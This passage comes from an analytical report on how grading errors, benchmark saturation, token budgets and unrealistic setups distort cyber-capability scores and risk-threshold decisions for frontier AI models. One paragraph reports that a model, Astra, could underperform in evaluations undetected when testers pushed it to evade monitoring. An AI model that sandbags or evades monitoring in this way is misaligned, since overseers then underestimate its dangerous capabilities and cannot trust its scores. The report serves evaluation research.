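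| SEC-Bench Pro | 183 | 0.5 points |
| ExploitGym | 869 | 0.1 points |

These are the largest possible effects. The change is smaller where a test averages several attempts or gives partial credit.

A large number of items can also be misleading. SRE-Bench's 262 compiled programs come from only 19 originals, with about 14 versions of each. A mistake in the objectives for one original could affect all its versions and move the score by about five points.

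Another difficulty arises as models approach a perfect score. If a share b of the tasks is impossible and a model solves a share s of the others, the impossible tasks make up this share of its failures:

b / [b + (1 − b) × (1 − s)]

If 4% of tasks are impossible, those tasks account for 8% of the failures for a model that solves half of the sound tasks, 29% for one that solves 90%, and 81% for one that solves 99%.

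CyberGym had not reached that stage with GLM-5.3, which missed the intended flaw in most of the tasks it failed. But scores have risen quickly. depthfirst reports that Anthropic's Mythos model scored 83.1% in April 2026 and that several companies now claim more than 90%.

SRE-Bench is closer to saturation. Astra solved all but two of its 262 programs (99.2%) within four attempts. If the objectives for those two are faulty, Astra has solved everything the test can measure. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, so that benchmark can't measure any further improvement in stronger models. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes it as saturated. A perfect score contains no false fails, so any remaining error must be a false pass.

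OpenAI used two tests to assess the High threshold, its internal capture-the-flag set and CVE-Bench, but has stopped using them because models had saturated both. It faced a similar problem with ordinary programming tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* reports that the best scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that the company then audited the tasks for faults.

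Even researchers who study thresholds can rely on outdated scores. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues proposed the full CyberGym set as an indicator because they considered it still unsaturated, with a top score of about 20%. That score dates from 2025, and Mythos had passed 80% three months before their paper appeared.

### Turning scores into expected harm

Anterola and colleagues want thresholds that outsiders can compare across companies, so they translate cyber ability into expected harm. For each type of attack, such as phishing or ransomware,

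expected harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm per success. They calculate this with and without AI, subtract, and add up the differences across all types. They then multiply the AI-enabled harm by a factor for how widely the developer releases the model. Public access through an API, the interface that lets other programs use a model, has a factor of 1. Restricted access has less, and freely downloadable models can have more.

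An attack usually has several stages, all of which must succeed:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k

Each factor is the probability of completing one stage, given that the earlier stages were completed. A percentage error in one factor produces the same percentage error in P, and errors in several factors multiply. For example, if an attack has five stages and an evaluator uses CyberGym's raw rate of 0.853 for each, P is 0.45. If the evaluator uses 0.788 instead, P is 0.30, so an 8% overstatement at each stage becomes a 49% overstatement of P. An evaluator wouldn't use the same score for five different stages in practice, but related tests can share a grading fault.

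An error of a given number of percentage points changes P the most at the hardest stage. If an evaluator measures 0.15 when the true value is 0.10, P is 50% too high, but if they measure 0.95 when the true value is 0.90, P is only about 6% too high.

Alternative routes have the opposite effect. If an attacker can get in by phishing or by exploiting a flaw, the chance of getting in is

1 − (1 − p_phishing) × (1 − p_flaw)

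If phishing has a 0.6 chance of success and exploiting the flaw has a 0.4 chance, and the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is 0.76. Lowering the chance for the flaw to 0.3 reduces the combined chance only to 0.72, because phishing often works anyway.

Subtracting the harm that would occur without AI can magnify an error again. Suppose there are 1,000 attempts a year, each success causes $1 million in harm, and AI raises the success rate from 40% to 50%. The additional harm is $100 million a year. If the 50% is overstated by the same 8%, the true rate is 46.2% and the additional harm is $62 million. False passes distort the estimate proportionally more when the real effect of AI is smaller.

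Other uncertainties in the paper's estimate are much larger, however. Anterola and colleagues calculate that a model like Mythos Preview would cause $67.9 billion of additional harm per year if it were publicly accessible. This calculation uses an estimate of $500 billion for yearly cyber harm without AI, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The result scales with that estimate, so the interval implies additional harm of about $14 billion to $136 billion per year. The researchers chose many of the other values for illustration and assume no benefit from AI-assisted defence.

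Their total also takes its main measure of AI capability directly from the success rate on a single test, rather than from the product of stages. The test, used by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in two of ten attempts. For Mythos Preview, an early report gave three of ten and a later evaluation gave six of ten, which doubles P without any known label error.

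The paper's proposed minimum threshold uses the same test. A model would need stronger safeguards once its rate of complete attacks is "distinguishable from zero" with a budget of 100 million tokens. The researchers chose this threshold because no model released before 2026 had completed the attack. To prevent one lucky run from being enough to meet it, they require the lower end of the exact (Clopper–Pearson) confidence interval to be above zero.

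This requirement gives no protection, because the lower end of the interval is above zero whenever there is at least one success. For one success in ten attempts, the 95% interval starts at 1 − 0.975^(1/10), or 0.25%. The rule is therefore equivalent to requiring at least one completion, so a single false pass would trigger it. If each attempt has a 1% chance of a false pass, a model with no real ability would trigger the rule in 9.6% of ten-attempt tests. Requiring two completions would lower this to 0.4%, but it would also delay detection of models that succeed only rarely.

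### Larger sources of error

The token budget evaluators give a model may matter more than wrong labels. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and Irregular tested models from November 2025 and earlier with much larger budgets than usual. The recent models productively used 10 to 50 times as many tokens as typical tests allow. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

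AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to a model's success rate. In its illustration, a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could take it across a threshold. That is a gain of 25 points over 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points per doubling. CyberGym's raw score is 6.6 points higher than its strict score, which is about what 1.2 doublings would add at this rate.

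The comparison is rough because the two studies use different tasks and AISI's example is hypothetical. AISI also notes that its samples are too small for precise success rates and that the software around the model may account for part of the gain. Still, evaluators' budgets can differ by much more than a factor of two. AISI's runs at 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, so an attacker could easily afford them.

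A budget that is too small has the same effect as false fails, and better labels can't correct it. An evaluator can detect this problem by plotting the success rate against the budget and checking whether the rate is still rising at the limit.

Lack of realism can bias a score in either direction. ExploitBench uses a JavaScript engine with many of its normal defences, but not a complete browser. AISI's network test gives every model the same initial access, so it doesn't measure whether the model could gain access on its own. Even if every check in such a test is correct, the score can still be weak evidence of how well a model could attack a defended company.

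Scores can also depend on things other than hacking ability. One internal test awards points both for finding flaws and for reporting them well. The specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber scored lower on it than the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* attributes the lower score to GPT-5.6-Cyber's shorter, less detailed reports. If the specialised model is the better hacker, using this score to measure danger would rank the two models in the wrong order.

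A model might even fail deliberately. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform in evaluations undetected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. The company reports no sign that Astra did so in its cyber tests. If a model did, its score would be too low even though every failure was labeled correctly.

### The case that label noise hardly matters

There is a good argument that threshold decisions don't depend much on these benchmark errors. One working exploit against the current version of a hardened browser shows that a model can produce one, and correcting the labels in ExploitBench or any other benchmark wouldn't change that.

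On 5 November 2026, OpenAI also rated a later model, GPT-6 Cyber, Critical, on evidence that relies even less on stored labels. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla classified as high severity. Even if a third of those classifications were wrong, 54 serious flaws would remain. OpenAI also claims working exploits for 948 Linux kernel flaws, 588 of them previously unknown.

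Differences between models can also be larger than the likely noise. On ExploitGym, GPT-5.6 Cyber (rated High) scored 32.1%, while Astra and GPT-6 Cyber (both rated Critical) scored 42.4% and 48.5%. The gap of about ten points between GPT-5.6 Cyber and Astra is larger than CyberGym's 6.6-point correction, although ExploitGym's own error rate is unknown.

Fast progress limits the delay that a scoring error can cause. OpenAI's capture-the-flag score rose by 49 points in about three months of 2025. At that pace, a 6.6-point error would shift the date on which a model line crosses a given score by about two weeks, which can still matter if the developer releases a model in that time.

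This argument works well when developers decide that a model has reached a threshold, because one verified success can be enough. It is weaker when they decide that a model hasn't, because they must rely on failures, which may come from a broken task, a faulty grader or a small budget. GPT-5.6 Sol's High rating was a decision of this second kind, since OpenAI based it partly on attacks that Sol couldn't complete. Nothing suggests that the rating was wrong, but a mistake behind it would have been harder to notice than one in Astra's successes.

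No label error is publicly known to have changed a threshold decision. The nearest examples are the three faults in Astra's evaluation: the remembered flaw in ExploitBench, the SEC-Bench Pro grader and the incomplete browser build. OpenAI found all three, and Astra still received the Critical rating.

Developers rarely publish enough to show whether a grading error has put a model on the wrong side of a capability threshold, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none exist. Astra's system card gives indicative thresholds for several biology tests but none for its cybersecurity tests. Without cybersecurity thresholds, or the SEC-Bench Pro scores from before and after the repair, outsiders can't check whether such an error occurred.
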